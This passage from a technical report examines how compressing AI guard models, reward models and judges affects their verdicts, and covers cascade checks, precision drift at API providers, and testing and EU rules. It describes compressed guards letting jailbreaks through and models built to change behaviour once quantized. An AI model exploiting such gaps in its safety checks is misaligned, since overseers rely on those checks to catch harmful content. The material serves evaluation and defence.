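| None | 0% | 3.2% | $450 |
| Those within 0.3 of the copy's threshold | 7.9% | 0.7% | $521 |
| Those within 0.6 of the copy's threshold | 15.8% | 0.07% | $592 |
| All, without the copy | 100% | 0% | $900 |

Sending about a sixth of the messages for a second check removes 98 percent of the flips and still saves a third of the cost. A guard whose scores lie further from its threshold would need to send fewer.

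The scheme works less well if compression shifts the scores of one kind of message by a large amount. Suppose compression lowers the log-odds of Turkish jailbreaks by 1.5. A jailbreak that scores 0.8 above the threshold on the original then scores 0.7 below it, outside the 0.6 band, and gets through. Also sending the original a random 1 percent of all messages would cost $9 a day and could reveal the problem, but slowly, because the sample would contain only about ten Turkish jailbreaks a day if they make up one message in 10,000.

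OpenAI uses a related arrangement for its own moderation. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that small, fast classifiers select which content the company's larger Safety Reasoner model assesses. Sometimes the larger model runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the model finds something unsafe. The small classifiers are separate models, so this doesn't test pairing a compressed copy with its original. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform its open safety models, which reason from a written policy. A team with that much data may do better to train a small classifier than to compress a large judge.

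For best-of-N selection, the copy could score all the responses and the original could rescore the best few. If N = 32, the copy uses half the compute per response, and the original rescores the top four, the total is 32 × 0.5 + 4 = 20 units of compute, compared with 32 for the original alone. This is harder to do in GRPO training because every score in a group affects the update. A team could use the original to rescore the groups with the smallest spread in scores, where errors matter most. Both ideas are untested.

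None of this helps if the aim is to save memory. A 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 14 GB at 16 bits, and keeping both the original and a 4-bit copy takes 17.5 GB. The original would have to run on another machine, and a phone that must work offline can't do this.

### When the original is missing or the precision is unknown

Teams that use an evaluator through an API may not know which version they are using. Several providers can serve a model under the same name at different precisions, and a routing service may switch between them without notice. Chen and colleagues therefore fixed the provider for each of their judges, turned off automatic switching and recorded which provider answered each request. If a request went to a different provider, they discarded the answer and sent the request again. They did not measure how much precision affects verdicts, so the risk is plausible but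 its size is unknown.

Some providers state the precision, as DeepInfra does for Llama Guard 4. If a provider doesn't, a team can score a fixed set of close calls every week and look for a sudden change in the scores. New software or hardware could also cause such a change, so the team would still need to ask the provider whether the model had been compressed.

In other cases nobody outside the developer has an uncompressed version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page says this 117-billion-parameter guard fits on a single H100 GPU, which has 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 234 GB, so the released file must store most of them at much lower precision. Keras, a neural-network library, offers a copy of the 20-billion-parameter version described as "de-quantized from MXFP4", a 4-bit format. Converting 4-bit weights to 16 bits makes the file larger but doesn't recover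 the digits that rounding removed. Anyone who compresses these guards further can compare the result with the released file, but can't measure what the first rounding changed.

An unpruned version of Llama Guard 4 may never have existed. According to the model card published with Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), each affected layer of the parent model, Llama 4 Scout, contains one shared subnetwork and sixteen others that handle only some of the tokens. Meta kept only the shared subnetwork, then trained the resulting model to classify harmful content. Comparing the guard with Scout would therefore mix the effects of pruning and that training.

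Labelled test cases are the only reference in such a situation. They can show whether the guard is good enough, but not whether compression caused its weaknesses. On Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of harmful responses in English and 43 percent on average in seven other languages. A team that needs reliable results in those languages has reason to look for another guard, whether or not compression caused the gap.

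### Testing the file that ships

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that a safety evaluation is valid only for the exact version of the model tested. Developers often test a model at full precision and then release a compressed version without repeating the tests. Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision and configuration they used, and to include open-ended answers in several languages.

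The essay's evidence supports its argument about testing better than it supports the claim that compression causes bias. Compressed models introduced stereotypes in 24 to 27 percent of open-ended answers across all the compression levels tested. The rate hardly varied with the amount of compression, and Ferrara acknowledges that it is less certain whether more compression makes a model more biased. A team still has to test the file it ships, as the essay recommends, because two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently, as in the panda experiment, and a developer can even build a model that changes its behaviour once someone quantizes it.

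Labels such as "4-bit" are not precise enough to identify that file. Ferrara writes that such labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases examined. The "3-bit" labels in *QuantiBias* overstated it. A record of the test should therefore give the file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), the rounding method and the average number of bits per weight.

The call for open-ended tests applies more to some evaluators than to others. A reward model outputs only a number and most guard models output a few words, so short-answer tests match what they produce. A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict needs tests that include the reasoning.

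European rules on advanced AI models could apply to a compressed evaluator in a few cases. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can demonstrate compliance with the safety obligations in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this part of the code is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. It would not normally cover a company that quantizes an open guard model for its own chatbot.

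Covered providers that sign the code commit to updating their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds, for example because its capabilities or tendencies have changed materially. If they made the change on purpose, they have to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Quantizing or distilling a model could trigger this commitment, but a provider that checked only average scores might not realise it.

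The code also has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The provider doesn't have to update such a model's report every six months or publish a summary. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that demonstrates the safety of its largest model and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says the comparison depends partly on similar benchmark performance. If so, a compressed model could qualify even if its behaviour had changed in rare cases.

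Samwald and colleagues list reasons for a provider to reassess its safety framework. The most relevant to guard models is that safeguards have become "materially less effective". A compressed guard that missed many more requests about biological weapons could fit that description, even if the model it protects had not changed.
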